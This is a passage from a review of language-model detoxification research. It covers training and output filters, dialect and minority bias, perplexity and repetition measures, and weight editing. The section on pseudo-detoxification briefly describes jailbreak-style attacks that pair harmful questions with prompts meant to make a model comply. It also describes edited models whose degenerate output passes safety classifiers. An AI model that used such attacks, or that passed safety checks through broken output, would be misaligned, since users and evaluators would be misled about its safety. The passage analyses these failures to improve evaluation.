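One intervention filtered the training data. The researchers scored every document in C4, a large web corpus, with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. They used thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, far below the 0.7 to 0.9 they consider advisable for moderating comments. Another intervention filtered the output. The model generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The remaining intervention, PPLM, adjusts the model's activations at each step.

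| Version of the model | Training documents kept | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Standard + PPLM | 100% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Standard + output filter | 100% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Training filter at 0.05 + output filter | 22% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
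| All three | 22% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Welbl and colleagues describe the best result on non-toxic prompts as a 17-fold reduction in toxicity probability. That ratio compares their 0.01 with the 0.17 that Gehman and colleagues had reported for a different model, GPT-2 with PPLM. Rounding alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 34. Within the same study, toxicity probability fell from 0.44 for the standard model to 0.01. PPLM contributed almost nothing, since the two filters reached the same figures without it. The output filter reduced toxicity more than any other single method and didn't require retraining the model.

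For the human study, the researchers prepared 300 continuations from each version. These were up to 100 tokens long and ended with a complete sentence, because the usual 20 tokens often give a reader too little context and a cut in the middle of a harmless word can leave a rude one. At least three annotators, from a pool of 49, rated each continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. They rated only the continuation, but took the prompt into account. For example, if the prompt is "Poor people don't deserve to live", the continuation "in nice houses" is toxic and "in squalor" is not.

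Detoxified models rarely produce text with a high toxicity score, so the researchers over-sampled such text and then weighted the ratings to correct for the over-sampling. They dropped the "not sure" answers, about 1% of the total, and counted both levels of toxic as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.48 across all versions, about as high as in earlier studies of abusive language.

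Human ratings of toxicity fell along with the Perspective classifier's scores, and versions with lower average scores mostly got lower ratings too. The interventions had therefore made the text less toxic to readers. But after strong detoxification, human raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. These false alarms included a description of a Belgian-style ale, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95. The exact rate of false alarms is uncertain for the most heavily detoxified version, because only three of the sampled texts reached the top score band.

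Across all scores, the correlation between Perspective and the human ratings fell from 0.49 for the standard model to 0.17 for the version with the strictest training filter and the output filter. A lower correlation is expected when nearly all the text is harmless, because there is little real variation to detect. Adding PPLM brought the correlation back to 0.49, and there is no obvious explanation for this.

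Many of the false alarms mentioned minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged continuations (those that scored above 0.5), and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. For "muslim" the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations at random and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The shares for "gay" and "muslim" describe only flagged text, so they can rise even when the model produces fewer flagged mentions of a group. Suppose a model produces 1,000 flagged continuations, 41 of them with the word "gay", and detoxification leaves 100, 30 of them with the word. The share rises about sevenfold, although the number of flagged continuations with the word falls from 41 to 30.

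### What the filtered models lost

Language modelling loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of an existing text, and perplexity is the exponential of that number. Both rise when a model gets worse at predicting the text. The strictest training filter raised the loss to about that of a model trained without filtering that had 417 million parameters, less than a third as many as the filtered model.

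Some of the increase in loss was intended, since a model that has seen no abuse should be bad at predicting it. On documents that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher, the loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52, so the typical token got 59% less probability. But there was also an unwanted increase on documents that scored below 0.1, where the loss rose from 2.30 to 2.47 and the typical token got 16% less probability.

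The loss of ability was larger on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage. With the strictest filter, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, well below the 41.9% of the small unfiltered model. With a threshold of 0.2 it was still 48.5%, so most of the loss came from the stricter filters, which removed much more of the training data. The strictest filter also made the model slightly less useful for recognising toxicity. PPLM's classifier, which uses the language model's own activations, had an F1 score of 0.78 on the standard model and 0.73 on the filtered one.

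The human raters noticed almost none of this. They also judged whether each continuation was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with its prompt. The average score for comprehensibility was 0.98 for the standard model and 0.97 for the one with the strictest training filter. Consistency fell from 0.92 to 0.90, and grammar stayed at 0.98. With scores this close to the maximum, the questions could hardly have separated a good model from a mediocre one. Welbl and colleagues also removed PPLM's most repetitive continuations before the raters saw them, which helped its ratings.

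### Effects on minority groups and dialects

Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data raised a model's loss on tweets in both African American English (AAE) and White-aligned English, but more on AAE. AAE is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, and White-aligned English is the term in this research for the variety more typical of white Americans. The standard model already predicted AAE worse, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77, partly because so little of C4 is written in it. Perspective also gave 27.9% of the AAE tweets a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets, so a filter that relies on Perspective is likely to remove more AAE.

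Filtering also created new gaps between groups. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering it did worse on those about female actors. Before filtering, it predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about any other ethnic group in the test, but loss on these sentences then increased the most. A small gap in loss doesn't show that a method is unbiased, because the researchers prove that even a badly biased output filter can raise the average loss only slightly.

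When the researchers used the tweets as prompts, the classifier's scores seemed to depend on dialect more than the human ratings did. The standard model's toxicity probability was 0.72 after AAE prompts and 0.59 after the other prompts, but people gave the continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. Welbl and colleagues see this as a sign that automatic scores are limited.

It may be one, but their human study was too small to tell. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, while the raters judged single continuations. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would mean that 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations are toxic. That gap of 1.5 percentage points is far too small to detect with 100 continuations per dialect and standard errors of 4 and 2 points.

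Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) reached similar conclusions about bias in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, using different methods and a different model. They tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 Medium: further training on clean text, PPLM, an output filter that picks the least toxic of 10 continuations, and GeDi, in which a smaller language model reweights the probabilities of the next token, much as in DExperts. They then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in AAE, equivalents of those tweets in White-aligned English, and tweets that mention minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Because the AAE tweets were paired with equivalents, differences in topic can't explain the gap between the dialects.

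Every detoxification method that could be compared on perplexity made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, disproportionately so for tweets in African American English (AAE) and tweets that mention minorities. Output filtering leaves perplexity unchanged, so it was excluded. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English, and GeDi at a high strength raised that ratio to almost 400. The GeDi figure exaggerates the practical effect, since GeDi gives some ordinary words almost no probability and its default strength produces nearly infinite perplexities.

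Xu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to compare continuations of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect. For each prompt, three workers saw one continuation from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, and chose the better one on toxicity, topic, fluency and style. All four methods reduced toxicity, and all but further training reduced fluency. Quality was consistently lower after AAE prompts, especially in staying on topic. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after the others.

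The two teams asked different questions, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the nearly unchanged quality ratings in the DeepMind study. A worker choosing between two texts will register a small difference that disappears when workers rate each text separately and answer "yes" to both for grammar. Welbl and colleagues point out that side-by-side comparisons can magnify minor changes. But their quality ratings came from ordinary web prompts, so those ratings can't show whether quality dropped after AAE prompts.

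Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so classifiers learn to associate words for minorities with toxicity. Annotators who don't know AAE also mistake harmless sentences for rude ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) collects the evidence for this. In a 2019 experiment, annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. In a 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

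This explanation fits all the methods in both studies, because each learned from such labels in some way. It also implies that the bias isn't an inevitable result of detoxification and that better labels should reduce it.

### Do newer models show the same effects?

Much of the recent evidence concerns single steps in building a model. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages, and 13 of them were more likely to remove pages in African American English (AAE) than pages in White Mainstream English. An automatic classifier had picked out the AAE pages, which weakens the result. When native speakers checked pages from C4 that the same classifier had labeled as AAE with at least 90% confidence, they found features of AAE in only 23% of them. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which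 a quality filter should remove.

The size of the effect also depends on how strictly developers filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) counted how many mentions of named people seven filters removed from web samples. The bad-word list used to build C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.11% to 0.13% of mentions in every group. In DeepMind's 2021 study, the strictest threshold, 0.05, removed 78% of all documents. Developers who filter as lightly as in the 2025 test should therefore not expect losses like those in the 2021 study.

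Preference tuning could teach a language model to avoid AAE even if its training data had never been filtered. Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), as summarized in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), found that reward models are on average 4% less accurate on AAE texts and often score mainstream English higher.

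*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), by contrast, suggests that safety training makes a model adjust its style less to a user's dialect. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B answered AAE prompts in simpler prose than the normal version did, with readability scores 11% higher and nearly the same accuracy. But this comparison covers only answers to AAE prompts, so the uncensored model could also just write more simply for everyone.

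Detoxification can damage output in languages other than English in a way that toxicity scores don't detect. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) started with seven models and 20 languages, and fine-tuned a subset of the models on English data. Supervised training on clean comments did little to reduce toxicity. DPO, using preference pairs that Lee and colleagues had made for GPT-2, reduced toxicity in other languages too, especially those that were common in the model's original training data.

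But the models also became less fluent in those languages and more likely to switch to another one. In one example, Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt with toxic German before the training and with harmless text in another language afterwards. The researchers calculated toxicity only on continuations in the language of the prompt, so the score would exclude this second continuation. They detected such switches by measuring language consistency separately.

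Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, found that toxicity can fall or rise depending on the training language. They fine-tuned a multilingual model, Aya Expanse 8B, on 300 neutral sentences in a single language and then tested it in seven. The average toxicity score, initially 0.23, fell by about 0.10 after training on Spanish and 0.09 after German, but rose by 0.10 after Hindi and 0.08 after Chinese. The Hindi result conflicts with their conclusion that Indo-European languages transfer better, since Hindi is Indo-European. Their other suggested explanations, a shared script and a large share of the original training data, fit the results better. All the scores came from Perspective, whose errors differ between languages, and nobody checked whether readers would also find the text more toxic.

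In their 2026 survey of multilingual detoxification, Dan and colleagues treat the suppression of dialects and identity-related language as an unsolved problem. They expect it to be worse in less widely used languages, where models may fall back on generic, formal or English-like prose. The studies they cite on the suppression of identity-related language all date from 2021: Welbl and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and the DExperts paper. They did not combine results across studies, so the survey gives no estimate of how large the effect is in current models. They call for benchmarks that could provide such an estimate, with annotation led by the communities concerned and measures of how well style and cultural content are preserved.

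Measuring the effect on dialects directly would require people to rate a current model's responses to different dialects before and after detoxification. Recent human evaluations are much smaller. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers a few of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. To check the automatic scores, two of the paper's authors rated Llama 3 8B's continuations of 60 prompts without knowing which version of the model had written them. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184, and fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79 on a scale from 0 to 2.

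Wang and colleagues report a 23.3% reduction in toxicity, but this amounts to about three continuations out of 60 and could easily be due to chance. The raters agreed on toxicity 87% of the time. Because roughly four fifths of the text was harmless, they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was about 0.6, which is respectable for two people who had worked on the same project. The evaluation did not compare dialects or groups.

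### What raters can and cannot settle

Human ratings can show whether readers find a model's output less offensive, which is the purpose of detoxification, and where a classifier wrongly labels text as toxic. But the results depend on the instructions given to annotators. Welbl and colleagues told annotators to choose "not sure" when in doubt, and then discarded those answers. Wang and colleagues told theirs to prefer "toxic" in doubtful cases if a reasonable reader would take offence, so a continuation discarded in the first study could count as toxic in the second.

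Toxicity is often hard to judge. The DeepMind annotators were unsure how to rate neutral reports about war, quotations of toxic text, satire, rudeness towards Nazis and sex education. Slurs that a minority has reclaimed were also hard to rate, because whether they offend depends on who uses them. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so shouldn't use such words, although they accept that some applications may need a different rule.

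More precise instructions would settle some of these cases, but people also disagree about what is harmful, even when they belong to the same community. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE, all with training in linguistics, to judge web texts. Their agreement on whether a text contained features of AAE was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance. They agreed much less on whether it was appropriate for a language model to write such a text (0.19), and no better than chance on whether the text reinforced stereotypes (−0.02).

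Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. For *AraDetox* (2026), a dataset for rewriting offensive posts in several Arabic dialects, three native speakers checked whether each rewrite had removed the offence, kept the meaning and added nothing new. Their agreement was between 0.72 and 0.80. However, they could compare each rewrite with the original post, while raters of free continuations have no original to compare with.

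Even when raters agree, they can judge only the text they are given. If a model stops writing about gay people, every continuation may be polite and grammatical, and no rater will see anything wrong. Detecting the omission requires comparing many outputs or using a measure such as the loss on existing text about the group. What users want from a model is a separate question. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which African American users preferred chatbots that write mainstream English. For these users, a model that no longer understands African American English is a bigger problem than one that no longer writes it, but the crowdworkers' ratings in 2021 covered only the writing.

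Sampling also limits what raters can find. The DeepMind team drew 105 of its 300 texts (35%) from those that scored below 0.25, the range that contains nearly all the output of a strongly detoxified model. Politely worded hostility would also score in this range, because the classifier misses it. If raters found nothing toxic among 105 texts, the true rate could still be almost 3%. Oversampling high-scoring texts works well for finding false alarms, but it leaves fewer ratings for finding toxicity that a classifier overlooks.

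Collecting more ratings exposes more people to abusive text. In the DeepMind study's well-being survey, 30.2% of annotators said at some point that the task had affected them much more negatively than similar work without toxic language, and another 32.1% said it had affected them a bit more negatively. They reported these effects despite an ethics review, training that covered well-being, the freedom to switch tasks or leave, and a 30% limit on the share of texts with a toxicity score above 0.5.

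Some newer papers use language models for some of the rating. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), for example, uses GPT-4o mini to rate the fluency of detoxified text. This saves money and spares people some unpleasant reading, but fluency ratings are easier to delegate than toxicity ratings because people agree more about fluency.

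## Text quality measures and degenerate output

A model can get a low toxicity score by writing badly, as bloomz-560m probably did with its short, poor continuations. Human raters would notice gibberish, but they are too expensive to use on every version of a model, so most papers rely on automatic measures of text quality. The most common is perplexity, which researchers calculate in two ways that measure different things.

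### Two uses of perplexity

For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the language modelling loss from the DeepMind study. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/30 would have a perplexity of 30. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons are safest between versions of the same model.

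One test has the detoxified model score human-written text, often Wikipedia articles. The test takes little compute and involves no random sampling. But the model always predicts the next token from human text, so its mistakes can't build on each other. When the model generates its own text, one repeated phrase can make the next repetition more likely, so a model that does well on Wikipedia could still get stuck in a loop.

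In the other use of perplexity, a separate model scores the text that the detoxified model wrote. This measures the output itself, but it gives better scores to predictable text, including repetition. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) describes output that cycled through the same phrases and had surprisingly low perplexity. For example, suppose the scoring model gives the first five tokens of a text a probability of 0.01 each, and the text then loops for 45 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. Its perplexity is about 1.7. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, gives ordinary GPT-2 output a perplexity of about 18.5, so the loop would appear far more fluent.

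Wang and colleagues calculate perplexity with the same language model that generated the text, so a damaged model may give high probabilities to its own damaged output. They also have GPT-4o mini rate each sentence, since perplexity can miss problems with readability and coherence. The ratings are 0 for gibberish, 1 for awkward or partly understandable text and 2 for fluent text. The scale is coarse, but a competent judge should give 0 to text stuck in a repetitive loop.

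### Counting repeated phrases

Repetition is also easy to count directly. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the distinct-n score is the share of a text's n-grams that are different from one another:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

N-gram fluency, also known as generation entropy, takes into account how often each n-gram occurs. If $f(g)$ is the share of the text's n-grams that are equal to $g$, the entropy is

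$$H_n = -\sum_g f(g)\log_2 f(g)$$

Papers usually take a weighted average of the values for pairs and triples of tokens. *Projecting Out the Malice* uses this measure to check for repetition, alongside perplexity on human text.

The output "Car. Car. Car. Car." has eight tokens, counting the full stops, and therefore seven pairs of adjacent tokens, but only two distinct pairs. Its distinct-2 score is 2/7, or 0.29, and the entropy of its pairs is just under 1 bit. An eight-token text with no repeated pair would have a distinct-2 score of 1 and an entropy of 2.8 bits.

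Entropy tends to rise as a text gets longer, while distinct-n tends to fall because common pairs like "of the" recur. Detoxification can shorten the output, as it did in *Detoxification for LLM*, where GPT2-XL wrote shorter continuations of toxic prompts after training on the rewritten corpus. A comparison of distinct-n would favour the detoxified model unless the researchers first cut all the texts to the same length. Very short samples may also end before a loop starts. *Projecting Out the Malice*, for example, follows Uppaal and colleagues in scoring the toxicity of only the first ten generated tokens.

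Neither measure detects nonsense, so a random string of words would get a nearly perfect score on both. If researchers calculate the scores separately for each continuation, they will also miss mode collapse, in which a model answers every prompt with the same polite, non-repetitive sentence. Pooling the continuations of many prompts before counting would reveal it, as would a search for stock phrases. *Detoxification for LLM* reports such a search on the output of the detoxified GPT2-XL. The researchers read every match and found only false alarms, so they concluded that the model's shorter output was not a sign of mode collapse.

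### ProFS, with and without its centring step

Uppaal and colleagues call their weight-editing method ProFS. Its centring step prevents the edit from affecting the average activation for non-toxic sentences, which carries information about common words.

The researchers used GPT-2 Medium to test the effect of centring, with 500 sentence pairs for the edit. They measured toxicity by using Detoxify to score continuations of the RealToxicityPrompts challenge prompts. They also measured the edited model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

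| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.00% | 29.70 |
| ProFS | 26.83% | 32.50 |
| ProFS without centring | 9.91% | 94.89 |

The edit without centring scored by far the best on toxicity, but the model produced nonsense. The typical Wikipedia token had only about a third of the probability it had under the full method. The model continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and what looks like part of a Latin species name, and "Bloody Sunday" with a string of punctuation and code fragments. One of the three printed examples still contained a swearword.

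The extra fall in toxicity probably came from this damage. Uppaal and colleagues found that, without centring, the largest difference between the two sets of activations lies along the common-word direction. ProFS removes only two directions from GPT-2, so if the rest of the edit was the same, the version without centring removed the common-word direction and one of the two toxic directions. Its toxicity score was much lower even though it removed one fewer toxic direction.

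An edit that damages a language model can also raise its toxicity score. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, editing the first ten raised toxicity to 74.63% and perplexity to 38.41. Editing layers 10 to 20 gave a toxicity of 32.04% and kept perplexity close to the original, at 30.37. The researchers chose layers 15 to 24, which gave lower toxicity but higher perplexity than layers 10 to 20.

They also compared ProFS with DPO on five models, using 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO. Each cell below gives the results for the original model, DPO and ProFS, in that order. The last column is the average accuracy on seven tests of reading comprehension, logical inference, common sense and school science.

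| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average on seven tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.00 / 36.36 / 26.83 | 29.70 / 29.86 / 32.50 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45 / 36.42 / 30.40 | 7.49 / 7.52 / 7.99 | 64.23 / 64.55 / 63.18 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45 / 23.96 / 26.03 | 8.22 / 8.38 / 8.83 | 63.59 / 63.66 / 63.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47 / 45.31 / 43.49 | 14.67 / 14.37 / 13.83 | 51.57 / 51.55 / 51.80 |
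| GPT-J 6B | 45.31 / 43.67 / 37.36 | 13.24 / 13.96 / 14.53 | 51.92 / 52.46 / 52.48 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models. It also raised perplexity more in four of the five, by 7% to 10%, compared with 0.4% to 5% for DPO. On Mistral-SFT, DPO was better on both measures. DPO might have done better with more data, since Lee and colleagues needed about 6,000 pairs before their training converged.

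The perplexity test may also be too easy. Both methods used sentence pairs that came from WikiText-2 prompts, which are related to the test text. This might be why OPT's perplexity fell. Fiction or online discussions would be a better test of side effects.

The averages on the seven tasks changed by about one point at most. For Mistral 7B, Uppaal and colleagues report averages of 65.32 for DPO and 63.59 for ProFS, but their scores for the individual tasks average 64.55 and 63.18, the figures in the table. ProFS therefore lowered Mistral's average by 1.05 points, not 0.64. Scores on individual tasks changed more. Mistral lost three points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and all four models lost between 0.5 and 2 points on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. The BoolQ result could easily be chance. If every change were random, the probability that at least one of the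 seven tasks would show a drop in all four models would be more than one in three.

A separate comparison used GPT2-XL to score text from each version of GPT-2 Medium. Perplexity was 18.51 for the original, 18.97 with DPO, 19.03 with ProFS and 26.43 with DExperts, which had by far the lowest toxicity at 13.87%. Most of the increase with DExperts must come from its strong reweighting of probabilities, whether that lowers or raises toxicity. When the researchers swapped the expert and the anti-expert, toxicity rose to 88% and perplexity was still 24.52. GPT2-XL was also trained on web text, so it may assign low probability to polite continuations of these prompts, which could explain some of the remaining increase.

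ProFS has a clear advantage when data are scarce or badly labelled. With 50 pairs, it lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 30.64%, while DPO left it at 47.38%. When the researchers swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels on half of 500 pairs, ProFS still lowered toxicity to 28.15%, but DPO raised it to 51.40%. ProFS finds its directions from the sum of the products $t_i t_i^\top$, where $t_i$ is a pair's difference vector. Swapping the pair's labels reverses the sign of $t_i$ but leaves the product unchanged, so the swap has almost no effect. ProFS therefore barely uses the labels. It removes whatever differs most within the pairs, so the pairs must differ mainly in toxicity.

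### Pseudo-detoxification

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found that degenerate output can also pass a safety classifier. They studied knowledge editing, which changes selected weights so that a model responds differently to particular inputs. Each of their attacks combines a harmful question, such as how to hack an ATM, with a prompt designed to make the model answer it. The tests therefore concern safety in general more than rudeness.

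A successful edit should lead to a refusal, but some edited models instead wrote things like "Car. Car. Car. Car.", which classifiers typically count as safe. Dong and colleagues use the term pseudo-detoxification for cases where measured toxicity falls because the output is degenerate rather than because the model behaves better.

The two editing methods tested were DINM and FT-M. DINM compares the model's activations for safe and unsafe responses to find where they differ, then updates the weights there. FT-M trains the model on safe responses without this search. The six models were Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B, all small open models.

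The main experiment used 50 attacks from the existing SafeEdit dataset. For each model, Dong and colleagues tried 1 to 15 editing steps and five learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the responses were safe, and a separate program flagged a response as repetitive if a single token dominated it, if repeated n-grams covered much of it, or if it ended in a loop of nearly identical tokens. The researchers set these rules to catch only extreme cases, so the true rate of degenerate output may be higher.

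With DINM at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and 10 steps, unsafe responses almost disappeared, but the output of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B was almost entirely repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without noticeable degeneration, and its output also became repetitive after editing with FT-M.

In Mistral-7B, weaker edits made with low learning rates caused less repetition, but the number of unsafe responses stopped falling well before it reached zero. High learning rates removed nearly all unsafe responses but made the text highly repetitive. A paper that reported only the safety classifier's results would therefore make the settings that produced degenerate text look best.

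Dong and colleagues replace the usual success rate with a count of failures, the sum of unsafe and repetitive responses. They then choose the learning rate and number of steps that give each model the fewest failures. For Mistral-7B with DINM, this led to a much gentler edit, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and two steps. For Qwen2-7B, it led to a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and 13 steps. The English results changed when they applied these settings to a different set of attacks, so tuning on 50 items doesn't guarantee a stable result.

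The failure count is a clear improvement, but its repetition detector would miss nonsense that doesn't repeat, such as the output in which a fox became an urchin. An evaluation would still need perplexity or a judge to catch that.

#### Several edits at once

Developers need to prevent more than one kind of harmful response, so Dong and colleagues also applied ten edits to the same model in sequence, testing it on all ten attacks after each edit. If the edits worked well together, the number of failures should have fallen steadily.

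With DINM, this happened only in Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became much more repetitive as edits accumulated. Ministral-8B remained coherent but gave more unsafe responses, apparently because later edits interfered with earlier ones. Qwen2-7B improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits. The experiment used only one random order of ten attacks, so the exact number of edits a model can tolerate is uncertain. Still, a method that breaks down within ten edits is of little use for general detoxification.

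#### Other languages

The tests in other languages used 100 attacks from two datasets, translated from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. In one experiment, each model was edited and tested in the same language. In another, it was edited in English and tested in the other languages. Only Qwen2-7B with DINM did consistently well in both. The other models did worse, especially when edited and tested in Bengali and Hindi, and in some cases editing made them less safe.

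Two bilingual annotators also checked the results for Qwen2-7B in English and Chinese. The table gives the number of unsafe responses to 100 attacks, first according to Gemini and then according to the annotators.

| Method | Edited in | Tested in | Unsafe before (Gemini / human) | Unsafe after (Gemini / human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | English | English | 84 / 88 | 7 / 3 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 86 / 90 | 5 / 3 |
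| DINM | English | Chinese | 86 / 90 | 3 / 2 |
| FT-M | English | English | 84 / 88 | 31 / 29 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 86 / 90 | 82 / 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 86 / 90 | 41 / 41 |

Oddly, editing with FT-M in English halved the number of unsafe Chinese responses, while editing in Chinese hardly helped. Dong and colleagues report little transfer between languages with FT-M overall. The table counts only unsafe responses, so repetitive output could account for some of the apparent gain.

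Gemini and the annotators agreed on at least 95% of responses in every setting. However, the researchers chose Qwen2-7B for this check because it had the least degenerate output of the six models. The check therefore shows that Gemini can judge coherent answers, but it gives little evidence of how well Gemini judges the degenerate ones that cause pseudo-detoxification.

### Incoherent answers that a guard model called unsafe

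Classifiers can also make the opposite error. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data, including school mathematics and science questions. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses.

One of the training sets was ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Models trained on it often gave single-character answers to the unsafe prompts as well, and Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe. For the version of Qwen3-4B with the best ARC accuracy, the share of responses labelled unsafe rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7%. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Llama Guard also labelled a Llama model's response unsafe when the model, which was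 trained on true/false questions, answered only "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, although this answer gave no help with the request.

This error can exaggerate the benefit of a safety method. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning to keep them closer to those made by safety training. For Qwen3-4B trained on ARC, Llama Guard labeled 48.7% of answers unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.5% for the version of SafeLoRA with the fewest unsafe labels. But SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so much of the apparent gain in safety could be due to Llama Guard having fewer fragments to misjudge.

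The researchers scored the models' answers with GPT-2 and found that, for Qwen3-4B, versions with higher perplexity also tended to have more answers labelled unsafe. They recommend always measuring the perplexity of a model's output alongside its safety. Measuring perplexity would have caught the problem here, but it could miss the loops that Dong and colleagues found, because repetition lowers perplexity. An evaluation therefore also needs a repetition count.

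The two studies used different judges and different kinds of broken text, so they don't show which error is more common. A detoxification method that damages a model can look better or worse than it is, depending on the judge. Dong's failure count handles both errors if the detector flags the broken response, because the response then counts as one failure whether the classifier labels it safe or unsafe.

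### How little a missing topic raises the loss

Perplexity can also fail to reveal that a topic has nearly disappeared from a model's output. Welbl and colleagues prove an exact limit on how far a biased output filter can raise the loss.

In the proof, the model writes a text $x$ of $n$ tokens with probability $p(x)$, and the filter accepts it with probability $c(x)$. If the filter rejects the text, the model tries again. Suppose the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, however toxic its classifier says the text is. The filtered model then produces $x$ with probability

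$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x)$$

Here $Z$ is the average acceptance rate. It is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the probability smaller. Because $c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon$, it follows that $q(x) \ge \varepsilon\, p(x)$. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and dividing by $n$ gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln q(x) \le -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x) - \frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

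The left side is the filtered model's loss per token and the first term on the right is the original model's. The filter can therefore raise the loss per token by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$.

Suppose a badly biased filter rejects 99% of texts that mention female actors. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and texts of 100 tokens, the loss on these texts rises by at most $4.605/100$, or 0.046, which increases perplexity by less than 5%. If such texts were already rare, the model now produces them almost 99% less often. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, they would almost disappear, but the loss would still rise by at most about 0.18. The increase is small because the filter lowers the probability of each text only once, and the loss averages that change over all of the text's tokens.

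Welbl and colleagues also estimated how much real filters raise the loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and ethnic groups. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and toxicity thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2, the loss rose by at most 0.05 for any group. A large increase for one group would still indicate a problem.

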